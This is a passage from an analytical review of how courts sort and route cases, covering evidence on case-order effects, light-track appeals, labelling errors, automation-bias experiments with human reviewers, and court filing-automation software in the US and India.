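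That conclusion holds only if prisoners heard late in a session have cases about as strong as those heard early. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked Factors in the Analysis of Parole Decisions*, learned from people involved in the hearings that the order was not random. The board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without lawyers usually went last. Those prisoners succeeded about 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with lawyers.

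Given these figures, the order of cases alone can make a judge appear to tire. Suppose a board hears ten prisoners with lawyers and then five without, and the judge is equally alert throughout. The success rate still drops from 35% to 15% late in the session, and it recovers after the break because the next group also starts with prisoners who have lawyers. Moving a prisoner from last place to first, with nothing else changed, would not improve his chances.

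But representation alone can't explain a fall from 65% to nearly zero. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard also objected that the original analysis counted postponed cases as refusals. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern persisted after they accounted for representation. *The Irrational Hungry Judge Effect Revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) used simulations to suggest another cause. Favourable rulings take longer, so if a judge avoids starting a long case just before a break, the last few cases will mostly be quick refusals. Howell notes that nobody has replicated the meal-break finding. The original figures are therefore poor evidence of how much a case's place in the queue matters.

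A court could make the same mistake about its own lists. If a clerk puts debt claims that defendants haven't answered at the end of each day, claimants will win more often in the afternoon. Someone who looked only at the times and results might conclude that the judge becomes careless after lunch. To test this, the court would have to hear cases in random order, or at least record why each case was placed where it was.

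### Light tracks and weak cases

American federal appeals courts must act on every appeal, but some appeals get oral argument and a full published opinion, while others get a short unpublished decision that staff attorneys helped to prepare. *Elitism, Expediency, and the New Certiorari* (Richman and Reynolds, 1996) argued that these courts had in effect begun to choose their cases, as the Supreme Court does. *Bottom-Rung Appeals* (McAlister, 2023) likewise describes a triage system in which judges give some appeals a great deal of attention and others hardly any.

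Between 2008 and 2018, self-represented appellants were twelve times less likely to receive a published opinion than those with lawyers, according to *Is Unpublished Unequal* (2022). Publication rates were also low for prisoners and immigrants, but high for appeals in cases brought by the federal government. This doesn't prove that the light track made anyone lose, since a short decision may be enough for a hopeless appeal.

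Two things can produce a gap in results between tracks. Selection means that the court sends weaker cases to the light track. Treatment means that the light track itself makes cases more likely to fail. Let F be the share of full-track appeals that succeed and L the share of light-track appeals that succeed. Let L* be the share of those same light-track appeals that would have succeeded with full attention. Then

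F − L = (F − L*) + (L* − L)

The first bracket is selection and the second is treatment. Suppose 20% of full-track appeals succeed and 5% of light-track appeals do, a gap of 15 points. If 8% of the light-track appeals would have succeeded on the full track, then selection accounts for 12 points and treatment for 3. Most of the gap would be harmless, but 30 of every 1,000 people on the light track would have lost because they were put there. The court's records contain F and L but not L*, so they are equally consistent with the track causing none of the gap, some of it, or all of it.

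The same confusion arises when researchers compare a court with its own past. Huang recounts that Judge John Gibbons saw caseloads growing while reversal rates fell, and wondered whether busy courts had become more deferential. Suppose a court reverses 150 of 1,000 appeals, or 15%. It then receives 500 weaker appeals and reverses 25 of them. The overall rate drops to 11.7%, even though the court treated the first 1,000 exactly as it would have before. Huang therefore measured civil appeals separately from the immigration cases that caused the increase.

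Selection is less of a problem in the case of the Board of Immigration Appeals. In March 2002, the board extended its streamlined procedure to all asylum and deportation appeals, which were most of its work. A single member could now uphold a deportation order without giving reasons, whereas three members had normally decided each case. The board then upheld deportation in more of its decisions, and more than half were unexplained summary orders. Because the board had moved nearly everyone's appeal to this procedure at once, the change can't simply reflect the selection of weak cases for it. But the board was also under orders to clear its backlog, and the same members might have refused more appeals under that pressure even if they had kept sitting in threes.

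A fast docket can also hurt people before anyone reads their file, by leaving them less time to find a lawyer. *A National Study of Access to Counsel in Immigration Court* (Eagly and Shafer, 2015) examined more than 1.2 million deportation cases decided between 2007 and 2012. Only 37% of the immigrants had lawyers. After adjusting for other recorded differences, the odds of winning relief from deportation were about five and a half times as high for immigrants with lawyers as for those without. Part of this advantage may exist because lawyers prefer cases they can win, and the records do not include everything lawyers see when choosing them.

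The harm a fast docket does by reducing representation depends on how many people it deprives of a lawyer and how much a lawyer would have helped them. If the docket cuts representation from 60% to 40%, and a lawyer would have raised the affected people's chance of success by 10 percentage points, the overall success rate falls by 2 points. Early figures from a new fast docket can greatly overstate the harm because the first cases to finish include a disproportionate number of losses. A judge can order a family deported on the day it misses a hearing, while a contested claim takes months.

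Moving some cases to a separate track may benefit the cases that remain. In 1979, the Ninth Circuit set up a special panel for bankruptcy appeals, which freed its other judges from that work. Howell estimates that the Ninth Circuit's reversal rate then rose by 1.5 percentage points compared with other circuits. The increase is statistically significant when each opinion is counted separately, but not when Howell compares yearly averages. The evidence also comes from only one court.

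### Labels that decide what researchers can see

Researchers have mostly asked whether case-type labels are accurate enough to use as data, and none of these studies tests whether a wrong label changed the result of a case. A lawyer who files a federal civil suit must tick one "nature of suit" code on a cover sheet, even if the complaint combines contract, fraud and civil rights claims. *The Use and Reliability of Federal Nature of Suit Codes* (Boyd and Hoffman, 2017) examines how far scholars can rely on these codes. Someone who collects fraud cases by code will miss every suit in which the lawyer ticked "contract" instead, even if fraud decided the case.

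Court outcomes are also hard to label accurately. Huang had to combine reversals with remands because circuits use the two words differently, and sometimes interchangeably. Howell wrote a program that labels each state opinion as a win or loss for the appellant by searching for words such as "affirm" and "reverse". It could not classify about 6% of opinions, and when Howell read 100 opinions himself, he disagreed with the program on about 14%.

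Howell treats these mistakes as noise that makes his estimates less precise. But errors in a yes-or-no label can also make a real effect look smaller. If the program mislabels the same share, e, of wins and losses, and p is the true reversal rate, it will report

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + p(1 − 2e)

Any true change in p is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2e when measured. If e is 0.14, a true fall of 4 percentage points appears as a fall of 2.9. A court that uses software to label outcomes, and then uses those labels to check whether its sorting does harm, could underestimate the harm.

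Mistakes that differ between courts or years can be more misleading. Only 33% of Virginia's opinions in CourtListener are published, while seven other states in Howell's sample have no unpublished opinions there. Courts tend to publish more often when they reverse, so a state can appear to reverse more often because the database lacks its unpublished decisions. If the database began adding unpublished decisions in the year a court gained judges, the new judges would seem to have lowered the reversal rate.

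### What carries over to software

Fatigue and public lists don't affect software, but the people who read the files it sorts can still run short of time. The immigration surge also shows how speeding up one office can affect decisions in another that doesn't speed up. When the board doubled its output, judges in other courts reversed fewer decisions in cases unrelated to immigration. Similarly, if a trial court accepted debt claims automatically but hired no more people to review default requests, its reviewers would have less time for each request, even if the software made no mistakes.

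The sizes of these effects can't be applied to other kinds of cases. A fall of 4 percentage points among federal appeals in the early 2000s, for example, can't be used to predict what a classifier would do to small debt claims, most of which nobody defends. Research on other court software doesn't provide an estimate either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review studies of scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date, and conclude that the scores have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges often override the scores. The review doesn't cover case classification, where the effect could be larger or smaller. Judges know that a risk score is advice, but they may not know that anyone considered a different track for a file they receive from the light track.

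Software sorting does give researchers a new comparison. If the confidence threshold is 0.95, filings that score 0.949 and 0.951 should be nearly identical, but a clerk checks only the first. A court could compare the outcomes of the two groups, much as Petkun compared motions on either side of a deadline, provided that nobody can adjust a filing's score to get it past the threshold. The results would apply only to borderline filings, not to a debt buyer's filing that the software mislabelled with a score of 0.99.

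## Experiments on people who check a machine's suggestion

Experiments can show what a reader would have decided without the software, which court records rarely do. Researchers give similar material to people with and without the software's help, and they already know the right answers.

Automation bias leads to two types of error. A person makes an error of commission by following a wrong suggestion, and an error of omission by missing a problem because the software did not flag it. Suppose a sale document is missing from Ms Rivera's file. If the software marks the documents as complete and a reviewer accepts this without opening the exhibits, the reviewer makes an error of commission. If the software flags only suspicious files and does not flag hers, a reviewer who therefore overlooks the missing document makes an error of omission.

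### Flight simulators

The distinction comes from research on cockpit automation in the 1990s. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on what appears to be the same experiment, eighty students each flew eight short flights, pressing a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on the map. Half of them had the computer's help. Across 100 events, it failed to flag six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters told these students that the computer could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

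Students with the computer missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Students made more errors of both types if they felt that the computer was now responsible for watching the instruments. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics: Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the results as a warning about cockpit design.

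But the computer helped on the other 88 events, where the aided students got about 83 right and the unaided students about 72. Overall, the aided group scored 88.7 out of 100 and the unaided group 83.7. Skitka and colleagues report in their abstract that people without the computer did better, but this was true only of the events on which the computer failed.

Whether such a tool helps overall depends on how often it fails. The aided students gained about 0.13 correct responses on each ordinary event and lost about 0.52 on each faulty one. If the computer had failed on about 20 events in 100 instead of 12, and the students had behaved the same way, the benefit would have disappeared. This calculation counts all events equally, but in court, one judgment on a debt that is too old to sue over may do more harm than several correctly processed claims do good.

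In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tried adding a second crew member, displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction, or telling students that they had to check every instruction. None reduced either type of error. Teaching students about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many events that the machine did not flag.

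Alberdi (2009), reviewing research on computer alerts, argues that the term "over-reliance" can misdescribe why people miss things, and so lead to the wrong remedy. For example, a court reviewer may pass quickly over unflagged files because she has only four minutes for each one, even if she doesn't trust the software. In that case, teaching her about automation bias won't help.

### The Los Angeles audit

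To judge whether software makes court review better or worse, researchers need to know how good the review is without it. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 debt-buyer cases, filed in 2023 and 2024, in which the Los Angeles court had granted default judgment. Trained law students checked each file against a list of legal requirements, spending an average of 14 minutes per case. Three students checked every requirement, and the researchers used the majority answer.

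They found that 4% of the cases had defects that should have prevented judgment altogether, such as a claim filed too late or no proof that the plaintiff owned the debt. In 10%, the plaintiff's figures were inconsistent in a way that should have reduced the judgment. In 32%, the plaintiff should have corrected errors in an amended complaint before getting judgment.

The court's reviewers seem to have caught very few of the serious defects. The researchers sampled 92 cases because the debt buyer had requested a default judgment in them. (The paper gives the size of this sample as 96 in one place.) Six of these cases had defects that should have barred the judgment, but the court rejected none of the 92 on any of the grounds in the audit. It did reject two other cases in the original sample for administrative errors, before anyone reviewed the request for judgment.

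Because the rate rests on only six cases, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 3% to 13%. Worledge and colleagues estimate that the court may enter more than a thousand faulty default judgments a year. That is roughly 4% of its 30,000 annual debt collection requests, but the audit covered only requests from debt buyers. A defective file shows that the plaintiff had not met the conditions for getting judgment without a contest, though the defendant may still have owed money.

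The students sometimes disagreed about what counted as a defect. On proof of ownership, they gave the same answer 97% of the time, but nearly all files pass this test, so two people would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 0 when the students agree no more than chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. The paper reports a kappa of 0.65 for proof of ownership, which implies chance agreement of about 91%. Taking the majority of three answers makes the labels more reliable, but with so few serious defects, a handful of wrong labels could still change the rate noticeably.

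### The Los Angeles experiment

Worledge and colleagues then tested their Default Assistant with 66 law students. After 80 minutes of training, which a research attorney from the court helped design, the students went to separate rooms in two groups. Each student received 12 cases and had up to 10 minutes per case to decide whether it satisfied seven requirements. Both groups could open the case files, but only one saw the assistant's recommendations and the quotations supporting them.

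The comparison covers 408 reviews, 204 in each group. That is about half of the 792 that 66 students would produce at 12 each, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The assistant raised average accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%. It also cut the time spent on each requirement by 25.9%, from about 49 seconds to 37. Over all seven requirements, the time per case fell from just under six minutes to a little over four.

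Accuracy is a poor measure here because only 89 of each group's 1,428 checks involved a real defect. A person who ticked "Satisfied" every time without opening a file would have been about as accurate as the students with the assistant. The following counts are calculated from the paper's published rates and may be off by a few because of rounding.

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant | Ticking "Satisfied" every time |
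|---|---|---|---|
| Correct checks, out of 1,428 | 1,262 | 1,338 | 1,339 |
| Real defects missed, out of 89 | 22 | 14 | 89 |
| Valid items wrongly failed | 144 | 76 | 0 |

The last column is close to what the court did with its 92 requests. Recall, the share of real defects that a reviewer finds, matters more to defendants. It rose from about 75% to 84%, but most of that increase came from one requirement, that the plaintiff must not request more than its complaint asked for. Students with the assistant found 17 of 18 such defects, compared with 11 for students without it.

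The assistant didn't measurably help with the defect in Ms Rivera's case. The reviews included six failures to prove who owned the debt, and each group found three. Across all the defects that should bar judgment, students without the assistant rejected eight of 11, and students with it rejected nine. Worledge and colleagues warn that the small number of defects limits what the recall figures can show.

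The clearer benefit was that students rejected fewer valid claims. Without the assistant, they wrongly found a defect that would bar judgment in about 35 of the 193 reviews that had none, compared with about 17 with it. This mainly helps plaintiffs with valid claims, who would otherwise have to wait or file again.

### Over-reliance in the experiment

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong suggestion on an item that unaided people get right. Measuring it requires a comparison group, because someone who accepts a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake alone. Worledge and colleagues found that students with the assistant caught most of its errors, but on some items they accepted a wrong recommendation where students without the assistant had answered correctly. There were only a few such cases for any one requirement, but they occurred across the requirements.

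A court that looked only at its average improvement would overlook these new errors. In an invented example, a reviewer working alone gets 880 of 1,000 checks right, while the software gets 930 right. The software's correct advice fixes 70 of her mistakes, but its wrong advice leads her to change 17 answers that would have been right. Her score still rises by 53, close to the 5.3-point gain in the experiment.

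The students also added little to the assistant's accuracy. Alone, it averaged about 93% across the seven requirements, roughly one point below students using it, and the difference was not statistically significant. On the check of the amounts requested, the assistant alone scored 93% and students using it scored 91%.

The assistant ran on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, so a newer version might make fewer mistakes. But people may check software less carefully as it improves. If the error rate halves but reviewers accept twice the share of the remaining errors, the same number of mistakes get through.

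### How the experiment differed from the court

Students had up to 10 minutes per case, while court attorneys have about four minutes. A shorter limit could make the assistant more useful, since unaided reviewers would have less time to search 55 pages. It could also lead people to accept recommendations without opening the quotations.

If a student ran out of time, the website marked every unanswered requirement as satisfied. Unaided students worked more slowly, so this rule may have made them miss more defects than they would have with unlimited time. The rule could also have raised their accuracy, because most requirements were satisfied. The paper doesn't report how many answers the website filled in. A court that used the same setting would favour the plaintiff whenever a reviewer ran out of time.

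The students were also new to the work, whereas court staff often have months of experience and get feedback from judges. Yet even without the assistant, the students rejected eight of 11 cases with defects that should have barred judgment, while the court had rejected none of its six such cases. This gap is much larger than the gap between students with and without the assistant. The students used an explicit checklist, which the court's standard procedure does not include. The comparison is rough, because the readers and the sets of cases differed, but it suggests that a checklist and enough time to use it may matter more than the software.

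The experiment lasted only four hours, so it can't show whether people would check less carefully after months of mostly correct recommendations. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the court.

### Does the form of the suggestion matter?

The assistant shows quotations from the file so that reviewers can check its answers. An earlier experiment gives some reason to think quotations are better than a summary. Worledge and colleagues report that Nielsen and colleagues (2024) gave 206 law students legal complaints with either AI highlighting or an AI summary. Highlighting reduced the time they needed by 30% without a measurable loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. The software is now old, so the 30% figure is a poor guide to current tools. But highlighting directs readers to the original document, which they might not read if they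 had a summary.

Highlights can still lead to errors of omission, because a hurried reviewer may read only the highlights and miss a page the software skipped.

*‘Just like I thought’* reports an older experiment in which explanations had no effect on how much Dutch police officers trusted a mock predictive policing system's recommendations. Officers followed the advice that matched their own professional judgment. If court staff behaved the same way, they might correct some of the software's errors but also ignore its correct advice when their own judgment was wrong.

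People may also follow advice about some groups more readily than advice about others. In two older experiments, participants judged teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants did not follow an algorithm's prediction more than a human expert's, so there was no evidence of automation bias. But in the second experiment, they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Researchers call this selective adherence, and it occurred whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

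Testing the software alone can't reveal selective adherence. Worledge and colleagues replaced the defendants' names in 155 cases with names that suggested different races and genders, and the assistant's accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups. That result is reassuring about the software, but it doesn't show whether a reviewer would accept "Satisfied" more quickly in a case against Ms Rivera than in one against a defendant with a different name.

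### Time pressure and expertise

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 trained experts in pathology, a field where people already work under time pressure. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then estimated the same images again two weeks later with an AI prediction. They had limited time for half of the images.

The AI improved the experts' overall performance, but in about 7% of cases experts abandoned a correct initial estimate after receiving wrong advice. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Experts with more professional experience relied on the AI less. Nobody made a second estimate without the AI, so some of the 7% could be ordinary inconsistency, since people often give different answers to the same question two weeks apart.

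Advice can also pull a number towards it without replacing it completely. Researchers often measure this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I)

I is a person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. Suppose a reviewer calculates that Ms Rivera owes $5,000, then sees a draft judgment for $6,200 and approves $5,600. The weight on the advice is (5,600 − 5,000) / (6,200 − 5,000), or 0.5. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's prediction influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did, and that the prediction had more influence under time pressure. Meeting the draft halfway is sensible if the draft is an independent estimate as reliable as the reviewer's. If the draft merely copies the plaintiff's figure and the reviewer's calculation was correct, the compromise adds $600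 to Ms Rivera's debt.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) argues that training in decision-making and in AI can reduce automation bias. It found that people from the US Military Academy were less susceptible to this bias than members of the general public. But people who enter a military academy differ from the public in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. The paper also warns that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. If a court taught its clerks to distrust its software, they could start ignoring correct warnings.

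### Parole decisions and sitting judges

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 members of the American public to grant or deny parole to candidates whose profiles were based on real criminal records. The researchers designed the AI's advice to be right only half the time. Participants made the correct decision 60.2% of the time alone and 59.4% of the time with the advice, and the difference was not significant.

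The advice still seems to have changed some decisions. Because it was balanced in this way, someone who ignored it would have agreed with it about 50% of the time, but participants agreed with it 58.9% of the time. In terms of J, the probability that a person gives up her own view to follow a conflicting recommendation,

0.50 + 0.50 × J = 0.589

so J is about 0.18, and the advice changed about 9% of decisions. Accuracy barely moved because some changes were improvements and others were mistakes. A court that measured only overall accuracy would not notice that roughly one person in 11 had received a different answer.

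The researchers then added a chart showing whether the AI was biased against a racial group. Agreement with the advice fell to 56.6%, not a significant drop. They also report that the chart made decisions fairer. The average gap between a participant's accuracy on Black and white candidates was 27 percentage points without AI and 11 with the chart. But each participant made only eight decisions without AI and 32 with the chart, and small samples produce large gaps by chance. A person with no bias who was right 60% of the time would show an average gap of about 27 points over eight decisions and 14 over 32. Daish and colleagues concluded from a simulation before the study that the unequal numbers would not matter, but chance could account for most or all of the improvement.

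These participants were not judges, and their decisions had no consequences for anyone. The Dane County trial of risk scores observed real cases, but only one judge. In the wider research that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, judges often override such scores, but not every override improves the decision. A judge may know something the score leaves out, such as a defendant's remorse, or may be reacting to something irrelevant, such as the defendant's demeanour. There is little evidence on when overrides make decisions better or worse.

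### Labels that nobody is asked to check

In all of these experiments, researchers showed a person an item and asked for an answer, but nobody asks a clerk about a filing that scores above the confidence threshold. The students in the flight simulator followed wrong instructions about two-thirds of the time and ignored them the rest of the time. Clerks who trusted the system as much would catch roughly 550 of the 1,600 wrong labels in the earlier example of a large court, whereas all 1,600 pass if no clerk is assigned. A duty of human oversight would make no difference to these filings if nobody had to open them.

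A clerk who never sees a filing forms no opinion for the software to override, so the experiments can't supply a value of Raji and Liu's J for routine routing. The fact that judges often override risk scores doesn't make automatic labels any safer.

The Los Angeles experiment began after the court had labelled and routed the cases. Before it started, Worledge and colleagues removed the two cases with the wrong creditor label, which was reasonable because the requirements they were testing apply only to debt buyers. But this meant that no student received a file with that mistake. None of the seven requirements involved checking whether the plaintiff was a debt buyer.

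Someone may still notice a wrong label later, while looking for something else. The closest measurement comes from the flight simulator, where students with the computer missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it didn't flag. Those students had been told to watch the gauges, which were all on the screen in front of them, but a clerk working through one queue can't see the files that the software sent to another.

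## Court software that accepts, labels, routes and ranks new cases

In Palm Beach County, Florida, 42% of court filings never receive human review, according to *Artificial Intelligence in State Courts*, a presentation by the president of the National Center for State Courts (NCSC) and one of its researchers (Clement and Robinson, 2025). Nine programs there do the work of 45 full-time employees. Counties in Texas and Georgia use similar software, and a family court in Australia uses an online questionnaire to help decide which cases need attention first.

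This kind of software predates ChatGPT. Court Tech Bulletin (2017) described a "Clerk Bot" in Okaloosa County, Florida, that entered information in about two minutes, compared with seven for a person.

### How the software handles a filing

Tyler Technologies, which sells software to courts, explained the process to the Texas Judicial Council in *Robotic Processing Automation (RPA) in Tarrant County* (2024). Five programs, which the company calls robots, work in sequence. Suppose the debt buyer had sued Ms Rivera in Fort Worth, the seat of Tarrant County, and she had uploaded an answer denying the debt.

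1. **Watch the queue.** The first robot monitors the state's electronic filing queue for new filings and locks hers for automated review.
2. **Classify the document.** The second gathers the details of her "envelope", the bundle of one or more documents that she submitted together. It downloads the PDF and works out what kind of document it is.
3. **Compare it with her data.** The third checks what she typed into the portal against what the document contains, and determines what to do next.
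4. **Accept, return or reject.** The fourth makes any updates needed in the state's filing system, then accepts the envelope, returns it to her or rejects it.
5. **Update the docket.** The fifth enters the filing in the clerk's own case management system.

The software also translates the state's standard filing codes into each county's local ones. The revision history of the Judicial Committee on Information Technology's *Technology Standards* lists new or changed state codes in 2019, 2021 and 2024, and the latest version adds some case types and removes others. After each change, somebody has to update the translation, or the software may put correctly filed documents under the wrong local code.

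Clerks handle the filings that the robots can't finish. In Charlotte County, Florida, which uses a related product, the software sends any questionable filing to staff and adds their changes to its knowledge base, according to Smart Cities Connect. This process adds no corrections for mistakes in filings that the software didn't flag as questionable.

The fourth step can cause a litigant to miss a deadline, just as a clerk's rejection can. If the robot returns Ms Rivera's answer because she mistyped her case number, the debt buyer could request a default judgment before she resubmits it. But she has more time to fix the mistake if she hears about it within minutes than if a clerk tells her two days later.

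An error at the second step could be worse because nothing would alert her. If the software labels her answer as general correspondence and accepts it, she gets a confirmation and reasonably believes she has responded. But the docket shows no answer, so a clerk who later checks for one could allow the default.

From April 2023 to April 2024, the robots handled 18,358 of the 93,593 filings in three Tarrant County civil courts and 12,755 of the 78,064 in its two probate courts. They returned 1.2% of the civil filings they handled and 1.8% of the probate filings. Tyler presents these low rates as a success, but they don't show how many of the 220 returned civil filings were really defective, or how many of the other 18,138 got the wrong label. Tyler also gives no return rate for clerks handling the same kinds of filing.

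### What the accuracy figures count

The highest reported accuracy comes from Palm Beach County. In a 2018 pilot, the county's software sorted documents with 98% to 99% accuracy, according to Brunette in *Humanizing Justice*, an article by a workplace consultant for Thomson Reuters. The county trained the software on hundreds of documents, and staff then checked every document it had sorted, which is a sound method because it includes those sorted with high confidence. But the pilot covered only a few document types, chosen because the risk was low. The figure is therefore weak evidence of the software's accuracy on the much wider range of filings it handles now, many of which nobody reviews.

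NCSC's *Improving document processing with automation* describes a Texas court's use of software from CSI, now part of Tyler, to check whether electronic filings meet the minimum standards for acceptance. At first the software got about 60% right. The court tried it on one case type, and staff reviewed its decisions and gave feedback. Accuracy rose to "almost 95%", and the court extended the software to other case types.

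NCSC does not define a right answer, which could mean the right decision to accept or return a filing, the right document code, or every piece of data entered correctly. Staff spent less time reviewing the output as it improved, so the later figure may rest on fewer or quicker checks than the first. Both NCSC and Brunette report that the software was more accurate than people, but neither says how accurate the people were.

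An accuracy rate depends heavily on whether it counts pieces of data, documents or cases. Suppose a clerk must enter five pieces of data for each document, and software doing this job gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, all five are right in 0.99⁵, or about 95%, of documents, and an advertisement could truthfully give either number. Similarly, if software labels 98% of documents correctly and a case contains ten of them, all ten labels are right in about 82% of cases. At 95% accuracy per document, that share falls to about 60%. Real errors tend to cluster, so more cases would be error-free than these figures suggest, while a few would contain several errors.

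Even the share of cases with an error doesn't measure harm, because it counts a wrong label on a change-of-address notice the same as one on Ms Rivera's answer. To measure harm, a court would have to follow mislabelled filings to the end of their cases and compare the results with those of similar, correctly labelled filings. Neither NCSC nor Brunette reports that anyone did this.

Tyler Technologies' marketing document *Automated Court Document Processing Solutions* promises that the software will review and docket filings as staff would, but faster and with "zero mistakes". However, NCSC reports almost 95% accuracy for the company's software, and the Texas project team had to persuade staff that perfection wasn't the goal.

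Other claims concern how much work the software does. This doesn't measure how well it does the work, since a program that accepted every filing unread would be 100% automated. Tyler Technologies' *Dallas County Proves AI Can Work Responsibly at Scale* reports that AI "fully" processes 90% of family and civil filings in the county's district courts and 70% of civil and probate filings in its county courts. Yet the county also expects to double the amount it automates by adding the remaining filing codes. That would be impossible if 90% of all filings were already automated, so the percentages probably cover only the kinds of filing the software already handles.

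Even the total number of filings in Dallas County is uncertain. In 2024, Tyler reported 983,000 a year. It later reported nearly 200,000 envelopes a month, or about 2.4 million a year, and each envelope holds at least one filing. The two figures may cover different courts or years.

In Fulton County, Georgia, 93% of processing is "lights-out", meaning no person takes part, according to Tyler Technologies' *Vision and Control*. But the time to acceptance fell by only 8% to 12%. One possible explanation is that the 93% leaves out filings that the county never sent to the software, as in Dallas.

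Fulton County's Superior Court uses the software for new complaints, and its Magistrate Court uses it for affidavits of service, sworn statements that the defendant received the papers. If the software accepts an affidavit that shows the wrong address, the defendant may face a default in a case she has never heard of. The county based its acceptance rules on the statutes and the clerk's policies and tested them one document type at a time. That is a reasonable precaution, but Tyler publishes no error rates from the tests.

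Courts also use software for choices that seem to go beyond data entry. Clement and Robinson describe a small claims court in Florida whose staff had to read every filing to check whether anyone had invoked the full Rules of Civil Procedure. Software cut this work from 15 hours a week to two or three. If it overlooks such a request, the case could continue under the wrong procedure. According to the Palm Beach County Clerk's *Clerk's Office Recognized for Embracing AI* (2025), the office also uses AI to review applications for indigency, in which people ask the court to recognise that they are too poor to pay. The announcement gives no accuracy figure for this work and doesn't explain who makes the final decision. A wrong refusal could deter someone from bringing or defending a case.

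### Checking for defects in India

Indian court registries check new filings for defects, such as missing signatures or illegible pages, and normally require the filer to correct them before registering the case. India's Supreme Court has worked with the Indian Institute of Technology Madras on software that finds such defects in electronic filings. If a lawyer learns of a missing signature while uploading a petition, she can add it immediately instead of waiting for the registry to find it.

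The argument against rigid checks is that they turn trivial faults into delay. Suppose a program runs 20 checks, and each one wrongly flags 1% of filings that are in order. If these errors are independent, the share of proper filings that fail at least one check is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

Although each check is 99% reliable on these filings, nearly one in five filings is returned to the filer. The software applies fixed rules, so it returns a filing for a misplaced page number that an experienced clerk might let pass. A case can't join the queue for a hearing until the court registers it, so a person seeking an urgent order may wait while her lawyer argues with the registry about margins.

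The delay depends on what the software can do when it finds a fault. If it only warns the lawyer and lets her submit the petition anyway, a false alarm delays her by a few minutes. If it blocks registration, she needs someone at the court to overrule it. Better forms would also avoid some of these disputes. The *Filing Fairness Toolkit*, from Stanford's Filing Fairness Project, recommends plain-language tools with standard form fields, and fewer procedural barriers to electronic filing.

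### Why courts want the software

Courts have good reasons to automate this work. Texas processes more than 9.4 million envelopes a year, and a clerk takes an average of 2.15 minutes to review each one. Tyler calculates that this takes the time of over 161 full-time employees. NCSC reports that one Texas court turned to software because its clerks could not keep up. In Dallas County, filings used to wait 48 hours for processing, and judges now get them within a day. Software also works after hours, when Fulton County's system processed 56% of its documents.

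Consistency is another benefit. Dallas officials found that clerks interpreted the requirements differently, so whether a filing was accepted could depend on who opened it. A shared rule removes this variation but repeats any mistake it contains. Supporters argue that the software also gives clerks more time for work that needs judgment, including helping the public. Self-represented litigants may benefit more from having a clerk explain a form than from faster data entry.

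Court staff also make serious mistakes that nobody checks. An internal audit by the Palm Beach County Clerk found that one branch had expunged a criminal case it should only have sealed. No second person reviewed cases marked for expungement. The auditors also found discrepancies in how staff applied fee waivers. A fair test of software would compare it with a real office like this one.

Faster intake can overload the office that handles cases next, much as the Board of Immigration Appeals passed its backlog on to the federal appeals courts. When the Texas court let its software run all weekend, staff arrived on Monday to find two and a half days of approved filings. They felt permanently behind, so the court now runs the software only during business hours, even though this makes intake slower.

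A rise in lawsuits by people without lawyers has added to the pressure. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share with a self-represented litigant had stayed at about 11% for two decades, then reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. Plaintiffs without a lawyer accounted for nearly all the growth, mostly in types of case that people had already often brought without one, such as civil rights and foreclosure disputes.

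The new cases took about as long to resolve as the old ones, but they contained more paperwork. Before AI tools spread, a typical self-represented case had 16.9 docket entries in its first 180 days. By the second quarter of 2025, it had 23.3. The number of cases also grew, so total entries per court from self-represented cases rose by 158%. Cases with lawyers on both sides also generated more entries. After a judge dismissed his handwritten complaint, a Minnesota man used ChatGPT and Claude to file a new one with 50 additional documents, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare*. Staff had to read and catalogue all of them before the judge dismissed the case again.

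Shah and Levy suggest sending simple cases to magistrate judges, lower courts or special triage procedures. They also raise the possibility of a new lower court that would use AI to do most of the triage in the simplest cases. If courts adopt such proposals, software will sort many more cases brought by people who have no lawyer to notice a mistake.

It is uncertain how much of the increase AI caused. Shah and Levy call their work descriptive because everyone got access to the new tools at about the same time, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. They also ran a commercial AI detector on 1,600 complaints. It flagged one of the 800 filed from 2019 to 2022, but 18% of those from early 2026.

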